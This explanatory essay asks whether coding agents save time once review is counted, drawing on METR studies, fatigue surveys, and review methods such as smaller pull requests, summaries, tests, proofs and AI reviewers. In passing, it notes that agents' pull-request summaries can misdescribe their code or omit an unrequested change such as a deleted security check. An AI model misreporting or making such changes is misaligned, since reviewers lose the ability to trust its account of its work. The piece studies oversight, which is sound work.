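An agent saves a programmer time only if it reduces writing time by more than it increases checking time. Suppose a programmer would take 70 minutes to write a piece of code and 30 to check it. An agent that writes the code in 7 minutes cuts the total from 100 minutes to 37 if checking still takes 30. If the unfamiliar code takes 100 minutes to check and correct, the total rises to 107.

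In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the total effect of AI on how long programming tasks take. According to Dubach, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) reports that the margin of error for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%.

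That result comes from tools available in early 2025, so it can't show how current agents affect speed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new ones 4% faster, but chance could explain either result. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Others found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

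METR's later estimates are higher but rely on weaker methods. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven technical staff in January 2026 to estimate that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It regards these figures as a rough upper bound on the true benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question (METR, 2026). One possible reason is that people use AI for quick extra tasks that matter less. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier mistaken impressions, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

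### Fatigue from supervising agents

Time also doesn't measure how tiring the checking is. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a summary of the consulting firm's own survey, concludes that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks. But supervising it can require intense mental effort, which may be exhausting.

The survey covered 1,488 full-time US workers, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue, and the risk was highest for people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. The figure for software engineers was 18%, according to ITPro. Workers whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026).

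Adding agents may also stop raising productivity. Big Medium, a design company, quotes the researchers' finding that productivity scores rose as workers went from one AI tool to two, rose less with a third, and dipped after that. If these scores reflect real output, a programmer with four agents may gain nothing from the fourth. But the survey relied on workers' own reports and can't show that supervision caused the fatigue. People with heavy workloads may use more agents and also be more tired. The survey also didn't test whether tired reviewers miss more faults in code.

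### Ways to read less

Splitting work into smaller pull requests leaves the total number of lines the same, but lets a reviewer finish one part, and reject it if necessary, before starting the next. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that maintainers merged larger changes less often for every agent studied, though larger changes may also involve harder tasks. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 28 developers in which reviewers reported fewer false problems when a change came in separate parts. The reviewer still has to judge whether the parts work together. For example, one pull request might store balances in cents while another compares them with withdrawals in dollars, and each could look correct by itself.

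Summaries cut the reading much more. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded to agents' pull requests and finished with them sooner when the descriptions were better structured. But the summary "Blocks withdrawals larger than the balance" would misdescribe the agent's code, even though it matches what the bank wanted. A summary can also leave out an unrequested change, such as a deleted security check. Duma and colleagues cite earlier research in which maintainers were less likely to accept agents' pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code, so reviewers may notice some mismatches.

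Lindberg, who writes about working with AI agents, describes skimming about a hundred pages of literature review from Claude and moving on before realising that he had accepted work he hadn't read. He built a dashboard that let him move between a single figure, the full text and versions of intermediate length. Lindberg warns that a model shortening a text may replace unusual details with typical ones, and in code the unusual detail may be the bug. It is therefore safer to use a summary to decide which lines to read than to read it instead of the code, especially since longer explanations can make readers more confident without improving their judgment.

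Tests check what the code does on chosen inputs. With a balance of 100, the bank's faulty code correctly allows a withdrawal of 50 and rejects one of 150, so a test of those two amounts passes. Only a test that withdraws exactly 100 reveals the fault. The reviewer has to judge whether the tests cover the right cases, particularly if the agent wrote them, because it may have repeated its own misunderstanding.

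A test can also pass by luck. The engineer in *Who Approved This?* found that a test on an agent-built pull request failed three of five times on a local computer, although it had passed in the project's automatic checks. If such a test passes 40% of the time, three runs will all miss the problem only about 6% of the time, but a green tick doesn't show how many times the test ran.

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, which states exactly what the code must do. A proof-checking program then verifies each step of an argument that the code meets the specification. For the bank, the specification could be that the code rejects a withdrawal exactly when the amount exceeds the balance. The faulty code doesn't meet that specification, because it fails when the amount equals the balance.

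The reviewer can then read one sentence instead of 400 lines, but has to judge whether that sentence specifies the right behavior. If the specification required only that no withdrawal make the balance negative, the faulty code would pass, and so would code that rejected every withdrawal. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so the code could still be too slow or record customers' passwords in a public file.

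A second AI model can read every line, but it may not know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which researchers planted one bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five reviews, the AI missed this, objected to an assumption about sorting, and declared the function correct. In a later test with four models from three families, detection also ranged from 0% to 100% when the models had no specification. These tests used too few bugs to establish how often AI review fails, but they show that repeating a review doesn't always help.

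If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, they will both miss only 4%. If they miss the same faults, the second reviewer finds nothing new. Using a different model may reduce the overlap, but neither model can infer the bank's rules from the code alone. If the bank required customers to keep some money in their accounts, `amount >= balance` could be deliberate. A person has to supply that rule or check that the specification contains it.

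The engineer at the start-up has agents review other agents' work, then personally checks the reviewers' findings. That check can remove false alarms, but it can't reveal a fault that the reviewing agents didn't report.
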